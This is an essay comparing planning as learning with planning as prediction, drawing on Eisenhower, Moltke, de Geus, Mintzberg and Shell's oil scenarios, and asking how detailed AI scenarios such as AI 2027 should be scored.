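# Planning as Learning and Planning as Prediction: How Plans and AI Scenarios Should Be Judged

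## What the two views of planning claim

People who study planning, or deciding in advance what to do, disagree about why it is valuable. In the view called planning as learning, it is valuable mainly because it improves the planners' understanding and readiness, so it can be worthwhile even if events turn out differently. In the view called planning as prediction, it is valuable to the extent that it correctly predicts what will happen. Soldiers have debated this since at least the nineteenth century, and company managers since the twentieth.

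The same disagreement now applies to detailed AI scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the best-known one, AI 2027, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American AI company, largely month by month, as its systems take over AI research and then become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Anyone can compare such a scenario with events as its dates pass, but it is less clear whether to judge it by that comparison or more by what people learned from writing and using it.

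### The terms

In everyday speech, people don't clearly distinguish several of the terms in this debate. A *plan* is a set of intended actions, with the conditions under which the planner would take them. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, and it works best with a probability and a date, so that someone can check it. "We will open a second plant if orders pass 10,000 a month" is a plan. "There is a 70% chance that orders will pass 10,000 a month by June" is a forecast. Events can prove the forecast wrong. Because the plan is not a claim about the world, events can make it useless or unwise but not false.

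A *scenario* is a step-by-step account of one way the future could go. Its writers may or may not intend it as a forecast, so a reader has to find out before scoring it. A *mental model* is a person's beliefs about how a situation behaves and what causes what. *Transfer* is how much the things people learned in planning help them in the event that actually occurs. For example, a fire drill transfers well if it helps participants get out faster during a flood, but badly if they learned only the way to one staircase.

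### Eisenhower's saying

The slogan of the learning view is "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." President Dwight Eisenhower said this on November 14, 1957, at a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of civilians who trained to fill government posts in a national emergency. He said he had heard it "long ago in the Army." The sentence is on page 818 of the 1957 volume of the *Public Papers of the Presidents*, according to Today in Science History, a reference site.

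Chemjobber's *Quote of the day from Ike* (2015) reproduces Eisenhower's argument for this at length. An emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned for it. When it comes, the first step is to discard the plans and start again. But people who have not been planning cannot start, "intelligently at least". The point of planning is to stay "steeped in the character of the problem".

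Eisenhower's argument from the definition of an emergency is weaker than it seems, because an emergency can be unexpected in its timing but familiar in kind, like a hurricane on the Gulf coast. A plan that correctly predicts which streets will flood is useful even if it gets the day wrong. Eisenhower's listeners held their positions because the government had a fair idea of what sort of emergency might require their help.

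The saying did not originate with Eisenhower. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) found that in a 1950 letter to an American diplomat, he credited "a very successful soldier" with the remark that plans made in peacetime have little value but "peace-time planning is indispensable". The version people now usually repeat, in which plans are "useless" and planning is "indispensable", comes from the memoir *Six Crises* (1962) by Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president, who attributed it to Eisenhower. As the quotation collection WIST (2010) gives it, Nixon's version begins "In preparing for battle I have always found", which presents the remark as Eisenhower's own experience.

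The half of the saying that calls plans worthless is much older. Quote Investigator traced it to a war correspondent for the London *Daily News*, who wrote in 1877 that plans are worthless once the fighting has begun and that everything then depends on "the inspiration of the moment". The correspondent said nothing about planning, so the remark alone is a case for improvising. Everything distinctive in the learning view comes from the half about planning.

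Eisenhower introduced the saying with a story, which Necessary Facts' *The Next Hurricane Harvey* (2018) also reprints. Before the United States entered the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth, Kansas, gave its students problems using maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne, in what is now eastern France. A group of reformers called this silly and said the college could cheaply get maps of places where the American Army might fight. So the students switched to maps of Leavenworth and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

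Eisenhower concluded that the reformers had tried to guess where the next war would be and had guessed wrong. The story supports the rival view about as well, because the maps the college discarded showed the right place. If the planning is everything and the plan is worthless, a student should have gained as much from a problem set at Gettysburg as from one set in Champagne, and the change of maps did no harm. If it did do harm, then the choice of place mattered, and choosing the right one requires forecasting. The old maps seem to have been right by luck, since Eisenhower described them only as the ones available. He did not report whether officers trained on the French maps did better in France than those trained on the Gettysburg maps, and without that comparison the story does not show which view is right.

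### Moltke's timetables and Moltke's battles

The best-known military remark on the failure of plans, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, is a paraphrase of Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff in the war of 1870–71 against France. In "On Strategy" (1871), he wrote that no plan of operations reaches "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (translated by Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell, quoted by WIST). He explained that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what comes after. Moltke's claim is narrower than the paraphrase, because he limits how far ahead a plan can reach but allows for plans that are sound up to that limit.

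In *The Franco-German War of 1870–71*, Moltke called it a "delusion" to think that anyone can plan a campaign far ahead and carry it out exactly. Shortly before that passage, though, he described a plan he had made for getting the army to the frontier, which the War Ministry and the General Staff had revised from year to year. For each body of troops, the staff had worked out the starting point, the day and hour of departure, the length of the journey, the refreshment stops and the place to leave the train. By his account, nothing needed changing when the war came. The mobilization order went out on the night of July 16, 1870, and when the king reached Mainz fourteen days later, he found 300,000 men on the Rhine and beyond. The plan covered the advance to the frontier in every detail, but commanders were to decide on the spot what the armies did after that.

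The French also had a plan, based on a forecast that the main German army would wait behind the Rhine. They meant to cross the river first and cut off the south German troops. Since they expected to be on enemy soil almost immediately, they neglected the stores in their own fortresses and gave their staff officers maps of Germany but none of France. They had to abandon the invasion before it started, and the wrong forecast had left them poorly prepared to defend their own territory.

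Moltke was not neutral, since the German plan was his and his nephew's preface to the book concedes that he arranged the results to agree with it. His distinction is still sensible, because a timetable depends mostly on the planner's own trains, while a battle depends on an opponent who is trying to wreck the plan. Winston Churchill made a similar point in a memoir that Quote Investigator cites. He wrote that the other side keeps upsetting things in battle, so the best generals get the results of planning "without being tied to plans". A former military and city planner who reprinted Quote Investigator's history on the blog Planet Planning objected to Eisenhower's saying for the same reason. The planner wrote that city plans are fairly stable because city planners have no enemy, and that having no plan in either trade means "winging it".

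Present-day American doctrine leans toward Eisenhower's view. *MCDP 5* (1997) is a U.S. Marine Corps planning manual that the Corps still lists as current. Its stated aim is to describe how Marines can "prepare effectively for future action when the future is uncertain and unpredictable". This emphasizes readiness over foresight, although preparation is broader than learning and also includes stocking the fortresses.

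### De Geus and the mental model

Arie de Geus brought the learning view into business. He worked at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell for 38 years and was its coordinator of group planning. In 1988 the *Harvard Business Review* published his article "Planning as Learning", which argued that the real purpose of effective planning was to change "the mental model that these decision makers carry in their heads", rather than to make plans (quoted in Leanpub's *Planning*). He linked this to competition, arguing that the only advantage a company of the future would have was managers who learned faster than its competitors did. That line resonated with many readers, according to Arthur D. Little's *The Challenges of Profound Change*. *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a page on de Geus's own website, describes the article as part of a debate within Shell, where many colleagues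 at the time doubted that "to learn" was the right verb for what happens when the heads of a large company take decisions.

The learning view must imply something that could turn out to be false, because after any failed plan the planners can say that they learned something, and nobody can show otherwise. The natural candidate is that learning transfers, so that people who planned for one event will act better in a somewhat different event than people who did not plan at all. The view should also allow that planning can make a mental model worse. For example, an officer who has spent years preparing to invade Germany has learned a lot, but some of it will get in the way during a retreat to Paris.

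### Why someone has to forecast

The opposing view starts from the fact that the size and date of many commitments have to be fixed before the need arrives. A legislature votes on next year's budget this year. An army that wants more trained officers in a decade has to recruit them now. In 1870 the Germans at first left three corps, 100,000 men, out of their three armies because the railways could not carry them for another three weeks. The French plan needed the main body of the army at Strasbourg, but the railways could take only 100,000 men there, and another 150,000 had to stop at Metz. Better understanding among the officers could not have made up for the missing track that July.

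In *Stockton Lecture*, De Geus (1990) himself gave a clear example of useful forecasting. In the oil industry of the 1950s and 1960s, demand grew each year by about as much as national output, and his colleagues argued heatedly over whether next year's figure would be 5.6% or 5.7%. With interest rates below 5%, it was better to build a refinery a year too early than a year too late. Building early cost the company a year's interest on plant that it was not fully using, while building late cost it a year of sales, which was far more.

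The reasoning generalizes. Let *E* be the cost of building a year too early, *L* the cost of building a year too late, and *p* the probability that demand will require the plant next year. Building now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Building is therefore the better choice whenever

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

Suppose an idle year costs $5 million and a year of lost sales costs $20 million. The company should build if it thinks the chance of needing the plant is above 20%. It cannot avoid forecasting, because building and waiting both imply a judgment about whether the chance is above that threshold. But the forecast may not need to be very accurate. A chance of 60% leads to the same decision as 70%, but 15% and 25% lead to different decisions.

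The case for prediction is therefore more modest than its critics sometimes suppose. Its defenders need only hold that some decisions depend on a quantity, and that a better estimate of it leads to better decisions on average. They need not believe that anyone can foresee a war or a new technology in detail. The weak point is that good estimates are not always available. Arguing over a tenth of a percentage point makes sense only while the trend holds. De Geus called those two decades a relatively easy time to run an oil company, but said that the industry's world changed considerably in the 1970s.

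Which view fits a decision, then, depends largely on how well anyone can foresee what the decision depends on and how long it takes to change course afterward. Forecasting is more useful for slow, expensive commitments in a steady world, and readiness is more useful for quick choices against an active opponent. AI is hard to place because it requires power plants and chip factories that take years to build, while experts still dispute the pace of the technology itself.

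### Three things to judge

People who ask whether a scenario was good may mean whether its story came true, whether its account of causes was right, or whether it helped anyone make better decisions. A scenario can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Checking whether the story came true means comparing its events, their order and their dates with what happened. Even a careful writer should expect a long, detailed story to fail this test as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A fair scorer will judge each step separately and consider how confident the writer was in it.

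The account of causes needs a separate check. Imagine a scenario in which spending on AI falls in 2028 because of new regulation. Spending does fall that year, but because investors have lost patience. A reader who trusted the scenario's explanation would then expect the wrong thing to happen next. The opposite error is also fairly common, when a writer correctly describes how one development leads to another but dates all of it two years too early. If Moltke guessed their thinking correctly, the French planners of 1870 counted on old quarrels among the German states to keep the south out of the fight after an early French victory. They probably got that cause wrong, because the southern governments were ready to put their troops under the Prussian king. The two views of planning are closest on this point, because a mental model is an account of causes, and a person with a better one should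 also make better forecasts, at least of the form "if this happens, that will follow".

Whether anyone made better decisions is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires comparing their decisions with what they would have done without the scenario, or with the decisions of similar people who never saw it. A good outcome does not show that decisions improved, since it may be due to luck. Accuracy does not show it either. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the warning turns out false because they acted on it, and a scorer who checks only whether the disaster happened will count it as a miss. A scenario can also be accurate but change no decisions because nobody acts on it.

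## Why planning could pay when the plan proves wrong

For planning to help even when the plan proves wrong, something useful has to carry over from the event people planned for to the one that happens. In his 1990 lecture at London Business School, de Geus explained how he thought this works.

De Geus observed that most companies die young. He put their average life expectancy at 40 to 50 years, and noted that a third of the companies on the 1970 Fortune 500 list had vanished by 1983. But Shell's planners had also found companies between 200 and 700 years old that had survived fundamental changes in their business. Most of the time, these survivors had noticed a major change and acted on it before it became a crisis. De Geus wanted to know why so many other companies fail to notice. The study covered only survivors, so it cannot show that noticing early kept them alive, since the companies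 that died may have noticed changes early just as often.

### From signal to action

De Geus divided a management decision into four stages. Managers receive a signal from outside, fit it into their mental model, draw conclusions and act on them. He said that many psychologists define learning by much the same four elements, so he treated decision-making as a kind of learning and looked for ways to speed it up. He also thought that in all but the smallest companies, everyone with the power to act has to go through these stages together. A manager who has reached the conclusion saves no time by explaining it to the others, because people who have not worked it out for themselves act on it slowly and badly.

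Much of de Geus's theory concerns the first stage. He retold a story from a psychology handbook about explorers who, early in the twentieth century, took the chief of an isolated tribe in the Malay Peninsula to Singapore for a day. After questioning him for weeks, they concluded that he had seen only one thing that mattered to his own world, a market vendor with a cart moving more bananas than the chief had ever seen anyone carry. De Geus used the story to illustrate the idea that people cannot see what their minds have not experienced before. The story is thin evidence, since the chief may have seen more than he chose to tell strangers. De Geus also thought that lack of experience could not be the whole explanation, because old and experienced companies miss signals too.

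De Geus found a second explanation in the work of David Ingvar, a Swedish neurobiologist. Ingvar held that the brain constantly makes plans for the next minutes, days and years, and stores them as a "memory of the future". According to de Geus, the brain then compares incoming information with these plans and takes in what matches. His example was a Frenchman driving through the London rush hour when the radio mentions a walkout at Dover. Most drivers would not hear the item, but this one does because he plans to catch a ferry from Dover that night. The example works only because he is right about the port. If he had thought his ferry left from Harwich, he might have missed the news.

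De Geus argued that most companies have worked out only one path, the operating plan, which usually does not reach far ahead. He proposed that they ask what they would do if an event happened, rather than whether it would happen. During 1985, oil company boards often worried about a fall in the price of crude. They discussed at length whether it would happen, a question people can debate for hours without reaching a conclusion. Daniel Yergin, an American energy consultant, told de Geus that he knew of no company that had asked what it would do if the price fell. Between December 1985 and April 1986, the price fell from $30 a barrel to $10. A board that asks what it would do has to decide, for example, which projects it would stop first and how it would pay for the rest. This gives it an option it did not have before and, if Ingvar was right, a better chance of noticing the first signs of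 a fall.

Planners still have to consider whether something will happen. A board may have time to work through only a few of the many possible futures each year, so someone has to judge which events are likely enough, or harmful enough, to deserve the time.

For the later stages, de Geus recommended play. Managers ordinarily learn by experience, which he described as experimenting with reality. He thought this was slow and closed off options. A proposal to shut a factory threatens people, so the discussion turns into a negotiation, and its single outcome becomes the plan. Meanwhile, the managers grow afraid of the consequences and stop considering unusual ideas, or they repeat what worked twenty years ago. He considered the most serious outcome to be "accommodation", in which a company cuts costs and waits for the market to return to normal. If it doesn't, the company enters the crisis already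 weakened.

De Geus thought managers could experiment on computer models of a company or its market, much as a child can try things on a doll that her mother would not let her try on her baby brother. He took the comparison from research on play at the Tavistock Institute in London. Airlines make pilots train in a simulator before they fly a 747, but companies let managers learn on the company itself. In a model, a team can work through extreme situations and find options it would have avoided in the boardroom. The team makes the actual decision later and separately. De Geus said this arrangement had cut the time between signal and action to a third.

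### How much Ingvar's hypothesis supports

De Geus first called it a hypothesis that stored paths act as a filter. A little later, though, he said the message of the research was "clear" and that people will not perceive a signal unless it bears on a future they have worked out.

Ingvar's *Memory of the future* (1985) was more tentative. It summarizes evidence that the frontal cortex organizes behavior over time and holds programs for future action. Damage there can cause a "loss of future", which leaves people indifferent, inactive and unable to foresee the consequences of their actions. The abstract introduces the filter with the word "Possibly", but its next sentence is much firmer and states that without a memory of the future the brain cannot pick out meaningful information at all. The evidence from brain damage supports the claim that people need the frontal cortex to plan. It does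 not show that a healthy manager with one plan notices less than a healthy manager with five, as de Geus's argument requires.

Joaquín Fuster, a neuroscientist who edited the journal issue in which the essay appeared, wrote that it took him some time to accept both the title and the article. More than two decades later he saw "profound wisdom" in the phrase, because it captured how far the frontal cortex is concerned with the future. He was praising that general idea, not the filter. *The proactive brain* (Bar, 2009) is closer to the filter. It proposes that the brain continuously generates predictions by quickly linking incoming information to memories. This is also a proposal, and it describes the mechanism as prediction.

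In *Memories of the Future*, Szpunar, Addis and colleagues (2013) looked for research on how well people remember futures they have imagined and found "a striking lack of evidence". The few existing studies were fairly encouraging about memory itself. For example, people who imagined a future camping trip later recalled more of the items involved than people who remembered a past one. But most of these studies tested recall after 5 to 20 minutes, and the longest delay was a day, whereas a company may need its rehearsal to last for years. Two findings are also discouraging for preparing managers for a crisis. After a day, people had forgotten more of the negative futures than of the positive or neutral ones, and they remembered plans for familiar events, such as a dinner party, better than plans for a trip to Antarctica. None of the studies tested whether an imagined future helps people notice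 a real signal.

De Geus also extended his argument from brains to companies. Brains plan constantly and automatically, whereas companies have to arrange to do it. The comparison may be helpful, but it is not evidence about companies. His advice could still be good even if the neuroscience is wrong, because people who have already thought through what a price collapse would do to them don't have to start from scratch when they read that prices are slipping.

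### Why a whole path is a poor thing to test

The paths that de Geus wanted companies to work out are sequences of events, and so are scenarios. Like the ten-step scenario described earlier, even a very good one will usually fail a test of whether the entire sequence came true. If it has twenty steps, each 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all twenty happen is

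0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

A writer who judged all twenty chances perfectly would therefore fail the test 88% of the time. If a less able writer produces a scenario whose steps are each only 70% likely, the chance that all twenty come true is less than a tenth of 1%. A pass would be strong evidence that a scenario came from the better writer, but passes are rare. A failure is almost no evidence of which writer produced the scenario, since both usually fail. Counting the correct steps distinguishes the two writers much better, because if the steps are independent, the first gets about 18 of the 20 right and the second about 14.

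The path with a 12% chance may still be the best single path anyone could have written, because the other 88% is divided among many alternatives. If the steps are independent, each alternative that differs in just one step has a chance of about 1.4%, so the original path is nine times as likely as any of them.

This shows that one test of scenarios is unfair, but it does not excuse every miss. If a writer gave each step a 90% chance and half of them failed, the writer was badly overconfident. Scoring each step separately is also difficult, because the steps usually depend on each other. If step four is a law that never passes, there may be no way to judge step five's forecast of how the industry would respond to it.

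People who use a path to prepare need less of it to be right than someone scoring its accuracy does. Even if the Frenchman's plan for the day had been wrong about his meeting, his lunch and the traffic, the part about Dover would still have helped him.

### What a rehearsal is worth if it may mislead

The value of a rehearsal depends on how likely it is to transfer, and an invented example can show by how much. A company thinks there is a 50% chance of a severe shock to its market. Without preparation it would take 18 months to respond, and each month of delay costs $10 million. The company can spend $5 million on rehearsing a shock of this general kind. If the lesson transfers to the shock that actually comes, the company responds in 6 months instead of 18 and saves $120 million. If the lesson misleads, managers spend 3 extra months doing the wrong thing, which costs $30 million. The company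 puts the chance of transfer at 30%. The expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

0.5 × (0.3 × 120 − 0.7 × 30) − 5 = 2.5.

So the rehearsal is worth doing, even though it is more likely to mislead than to help. But the gain is small and disappears if the chance of transfer falls below about 27%.

In general, let *q* be the chance of the shock, *S* the saving if the lesson transfers, *M* the loss if it misleads and *C* the cost of planning. Planning pays when the chance of transfer is above

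(*M* + *C*/*q*) / (*S* + *M*).

In the example, the threshold is (30 + 10) / 150, or about 27%. If the rehearsal cost nothing, the threshold would still be 20%, because a misleading lesson does harm. If the chance of the shock were 10% instead of 50%, the threshold would rise to 53%. A company therefore has to estimate the chance of the shock, at least roughly, to know whether a rehearsal is worth its cost.

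Learning from the past can do harm in practice. After the 1973 oil crisis sent prices up, Shell put up to 70% of its available capital into finding and producing oil, according to de Geus. That part of the business had grown from about 30% of the group's portfolio to about 50% by the time the price collapsed in 1986. Shell had drawn a reasonable lesson from the first shock, but it left the company more exposed to the next. People who know little about a new situation may be the most easily misled. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* describes experiments in which participants read different lessons from the past and then made predictions about current political events. In the first study, the lessons shifted predictions only among participants who knew less about the current situation.

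Transfer is more likely when the planners were right about something that the rehearsed event and the real one have in common. This may be a cause, such as how quickly customers switch to other fuels when prices rise, or a fact about the company, such as who has the authority to close a refinery. Transfer can still happen if the planners were wrong about the date, the trigger and most of the story. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of people who learned by building or using models of complex systems, and one of the findings it reports is consistent with this. In laboratory experiments by Gary and Wood, people with more accurate mental models made better decisions, but they only needed an accurate picture of the most important dynamics, not of the whole system.

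Planners therefore need less foresight under the learning view than under the prediction view, but they still need some. If they are wrong about the causes as well as the events, the chance of transfer probably falls below the threshold, and the company would do better to keep its $5 million.

### Learning without feedback

De Geus's list of stages ends with acting, with no later step in which the team compares what happened with what it expected. In *Systems Thinking and Organizational Learning*, Senge and Sterman used a cycle taken from the philosopher John Dewey, in which people discover, invent, produce and then reflect. A team that never reflects can finish an exercise more confident in a wrong model.

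If Ingvar's filter exists, it makes this worse, because managers who notice mainly what fits the paths they have worked out will tend to overlook evidence that all of those paths are wrong. De Geus could reply that the stages repeat, so the next signal is feedback on the last action, and that a team with several paths is less likely to miss such evidence than a team with one. But several paths help only if they differ on the assumption that proves wrong, and five scenarios for the oil price may all assume that demand for oil will keep growing.

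Faster learning in a group also has a drawback. *Variety-seeking, learning and performance* describes a model by the organization theorist March in which members of an organization learn from a shared body of beliefs, while those beliefs improve by drawing on members who know better. The beliefs can improve only if some members still disagree with them. When everyone conforms quickly, the organization has nobody left to learn from, and in the long run it performs worse than one whose members conform slowly. De Geus wanted a management team to reach a shared model quickly, so his method may run into this problem unless someone protects the dissenters.

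Senge and Sterman had a partial answer. In their method, managers map their assumptions and then build a simple computer model from the map. Senge and Sterman found that experienced managers often understand each part of a business but draw wrong conclusions about what happens when the parts interact. The computer works out the interactions, so managers can find a contradiction in their strategy before events expose it. This feedback only shows whether the managers' beliefs are consistent with one another, and consistent beliefs can be false. Senge and Sterman conceded that such a model is not guaranteed to predict what a new policy would do. They wanted managers to then test their ideas, first against data and later through real changes in the company. With such testing, the learning view can meet the objection, but the testing consists largely of checking predictions.

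### "We learned a lot"

Planners who say after a failed forecast that the planning was still useful may be sincere and even correct, but they could say the same after any failure, so their word alone gives an outsider no reason to believe it. The same problem arises for the many people who build models of organizations and consider the process more important than the finished model. Vennix and Scheper (1990), in *Modeling as Organizational Learning*, asked how anyone could establish that such a process had led an organization to learn.

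Participants' own impressions are a poor guide. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, on de Geus's website, describes a consulting unit inside Shell that helped management teams with problems they had failed to solve. The consultants interviewed each manager privately and reported the results to the team, which then built a shared map of its situation. The unit worked with about 40 companies and business units in four years. Teams liked the reviews so much that top management worried they were calling in the consultants whenever a decision was hard, and many difficult decisions did follow the reviews. But when Shell checked two to three years later, it found "not a trace" of the more systematic methods the consultants had introduced.

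These reviews seem to have helped teams with the problem at hand, and by that standard they may have been worth the money. The consultants had hoped the reviews would also teach the teams to make better decisions in general, but that did not happen. Senge and Sterman reported the same pattern with outside experts, who may change what managers think about one issue but rarely change how managers think about later ones. They also wrote that the full benefits of a good learning process may take years to appear and that new ideas may be hard to trace back to it. That could well be true, but it makes the claim that the process works nearly impossible to refute.

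The best reply to the objection is to say beforehand what the learning should change. A company could write down how it would respond to a price collapse, both before and after rehearsing one, and later see which version it followed. It could also measure how long its next big decision takes. It should measure understanding and performance separately, because the studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed suggest that neither is a reliable sign of the other. People can get good at a simulation without understanding it. The same review found that all eight studies that measured decision quality were laboratory experiments, so the field had no evidence that working with a model improves decisions in real organizations. Researchers had also barely tested whether the learning lasts or transfers. The defense can be tested, but as of 2026 modelers had mostly not tested it in real organizations.

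### Mintzberg and learning by acting

Henry Mintzberg, a professor of management at McGill University, doubted that the learning comes from planning. He defined planning as a formal procedure that breaks strategy-making into steps and ends in an integrated set of decisions. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part I*, he argued that such a procedure cannot create a strategy, because analysis breaks things into parts and a strategy has to combine them. He described what companies called strategic planning as "strategic programming", which means working out the consequences of an existing strategy. At a supermarket chain he studied, the founder had already decided to move into shopping centers, and planning settled how many stores to open and when.

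He argued that strategies come from a leader's vision or from people trying things and noticing what works. Thinking guides action, he wrote, but "we also act in order to think". Managers who plan from headquarters miss details they could learn from. He cited the First World War battle of Passchendaele, where the plan was complete before the fighting started and did not allow for the steady rain that followed. By one account he quoted, no senior officer visited the battlefield in four months, and the chief of staff learned only afterward that he had been sending men through deep mud.

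Mintzberg also criticized the prediction view. He ridiculed a 1965 textbook by Igor Ansoff that defined a firm's planning horizon as the period over which it can forecast to within about 20%, and asked how a firm could know how long that was. He also quoted the forecasting researcher Spiros Makridakis, who thought that sudden breaks such as new technologies were "practically impossible" to forecast and that companies could do little except be ready, in a general way, to react quickly.

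Mintzberg and de Geus disagree partly over the word "planning". Mintzberg attacked a formal procedure, whereas de Geus was describing games and conversations. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, Mintzberg (1994) even quoted de Geus approvingly on changing managers' mental models, as an example of what planners can usefully do. They differ more over where managers should learn. De Geus considered learning from real decisions too slow and too frightening, while Mintzberg thought that managers must be close to the work to have anything to learn from.

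*Putting the individual in the context of the organization* recounts Levinthal and March's argument that learning by acting is short-sighted, because people give more weight to results that are close in time and place. A manager who cuts the training budget sees the saving this quarter, but the resulting shortage of skilled staff may appear three years later in another department. Trial and error is also too expensive or dangerous in some cases, such as nuclear accidents. Mintzberg's advice is probably better for a supermarket that can open one store and see how it does, but an imperfect rehearsal may be the only practice available for a rare and damaging event.

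Mintzberg wrote that every workable strategy is partly deliberate and partly emerges along the way, and that a company with no deliberate part to its strategy is unwilling to think before it acts. He also described a use for formal plans that relates to the step missing from de Geus's list. A plan specifies what each department should do and what should result, so managers can compare their expectations with actual performance and use the difference when they next make strategy. To do that, they need to have recorded their expectations before they knew the outcome.

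## What Shell's planners reported

From 1971, Shell's planners recorded their expectations in advance in books of scenarios for the company's managers. Several planners later described how the managers responded. These accounts are the best-known evidence that planning can work as learning. Most come from people who made the scenarios, and some of them later sold the method as consultants.

Such reports can show that something is possible, for example that managers will prepare for an event they do not expect, but they cannot show how often the method works or what Shell would have done without it. Insiders' reports of failures are more believable than their reports of successes, because insiders have less reason to exaggerate failures.

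### How Wack's team built the scenarios

Pierre Wack, a French economist, ran the part of Shell's planning department that studied the business environment from 1971 to 1981. His *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives the fullest account of the early work. From 1965, Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed "more of the same". Six years was too short for oil projects, so the company also tried looking 15 years ahead and further. These studies suggested that sellers would soon have more bargaining power than buyers in the oil market and that Middle Eastern producers would limit their output.

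Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary. Nobody knew how much natural gas France would have or whether it would open up its oil market, so combining the two questions gave four scenarios, but they did not help anyone make a decision. In 1971 the planners gave Shell's top managers four scenarios for the whole group. One continued existing trends, one had the producing countries triple their tax on oil, one had economic growth at half the usual rate, and one had coal and nuclear power take business from oil. These scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers could not use them.

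Wack thought the managers could handle uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling, using geological theory and comparisons with similar rocks elsewhere. The scenarios, however, gave them several possible outcomes and no basis for judging between them.

Shell's planners separated what was predetermined from what was uncertain. Wack called an event predetermined if it had already happened, or almost certainly would, but its consequences had not yet unfolded. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that. Anyone who knows about the rain can forecast this. Planners need different scenarios only for what remains uncertain.

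To find the predetermined elements in the oil business, the team studied the main countries one at a time. It expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, which would give Iran reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. Wack wrote that Shell would have done the same in Iran's position. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but it had no good use for the extra money, and inflation would erode whatever it saved. By Wack's account, no exporter had both ample reserves and the ability to spend the income from them. The importing countries, however, needed more oil every year. The planners concluded that supply would fall short of demand because each producer would be acting sensibly.

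In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios. Three included a disruption in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement. These three differed in whether companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. The other three described what would have to happen to avoid a disruption, and the planners designed them to be hard to believe.

One of these scenarios needed three miracles. First, exploration had to succeed in every oil region at once, and Shell's staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. With four independent regions, for example, the chance of all succeeding would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Second, producing countries had to be happy to use up their oil for money they could not spend. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or unusual peaks in demand, because no spare capacity would be left to deal with them.

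A long list of necessary steps usually counts against a scenario. Wack's team applied this reasoning to the managers' existing view of the future by showing how many things had to go right for business to continue as usual.

Wack presented scenarios as an alternative to forecasting and argued that companies should not look for better forecasters. But calling a disruption predetermined is a very confident forecast. By 1973 the planners said they "knew it would happen", though they did not know when it would come or how high prices would go.

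### Before and after October 1973

The 1972 presentation persuaded top managers to use scenarios more widely and to warn the governments of importing countries. The next level of managers also liked what they heard. In the following months, though, Wack found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on it.

This shocked the planners. They believed their forecast and their audience seemed to accept it, but most of the company went on as before. Wack decided that their real task was to change the managers' picture of how the world worked. The learning view at Shell therefore grew partly out of the planners' failure to get managers to act on a prediction.

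For the 1973 scenarios, the planners dropped the three scenarios that had no disruption. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and called the coming period "the rapids". For managers who still hoped to expand, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. Those were typical times for bringing a new plant into service and for paying it off, so managers could work out how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that their industry was about to become slow-growing. Since nobody knew when the disruption would come, the planners simulated a shock before, during and after an economic downturn.

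Wack wrote that these scenarios succeeded because they addressed the managers' deepest concerns. But he also wrote that the events of October soon convinced any managers who were not fully convinced. That month, war broke out in the Middle East and Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. His account therefore does not establish how many managers had changed their minds before then. He described the later effect mainly as a shared understanding. Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand knew what "the rapids" meant, so each could adapt to conditions in its own country without detailed orders from the center.

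strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* (2003) goes further. It reports that Shell began cutting waste before the crisis, which put it in an enviable position. In the late 1960s *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies because of its weak finances, but it became one of the industry's two leaders. The other was Exxon, whose rise the magazine did not attribute to scenarios.

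As a forecast, the work was right about the direction and much of the cause, but the disruption came about two years earlier than expected and prices went much higher. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on later scenarios, gives prices from the original scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). In January 1971, Shell's planners could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, their highest scenario price was $6.15. The magazine *strategy+business* reports that the planners' message in this period included prices as high as $10, and that the actual price reached $13 by 1975. Jefferson's figure is probably the better guide to what managers had in writing.

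The historian Turnbull (2022) found in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* that other oil companies, not just Shell, warned governments of shortages. So if Shell did respond better than its rivals, the forecast alone may not explain why. Preparation could explain it, but so could better finances, better managers or luck.

### The $15 exercise

The best-known case of planning as learning at Shell concerns a fall in the price of oil. According to de Geus's 1988 article, the planners had a scenario in 1984 with oil at $15 a barrel, when the price was $28. They wanted senior managers throughout the company to start thinking about such a world as early as possible in 1985. The managers replied that the planners should first tell them when the price would fall, how far, and how long the drop would last.

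The planners could not answer, so they asked the managers to assume that the fall had already happened. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* describes the assignment, which was set in April 1986, after oil had dropped from $30 at the end of 1985 to $16. The managers had to say what they thought their government and their competitors would do, and "what, if anything," they would do themselves.

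The Systems Thinker reports that by the time the actual oil price reached about $10 in April 1986, the discussions had led Shell to assign 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. Shell announced two new oil fields in the North Sea while other companies announced layoffs and slowed refinery investment. It also gave its operating companies more freedom when others were tightening central control.

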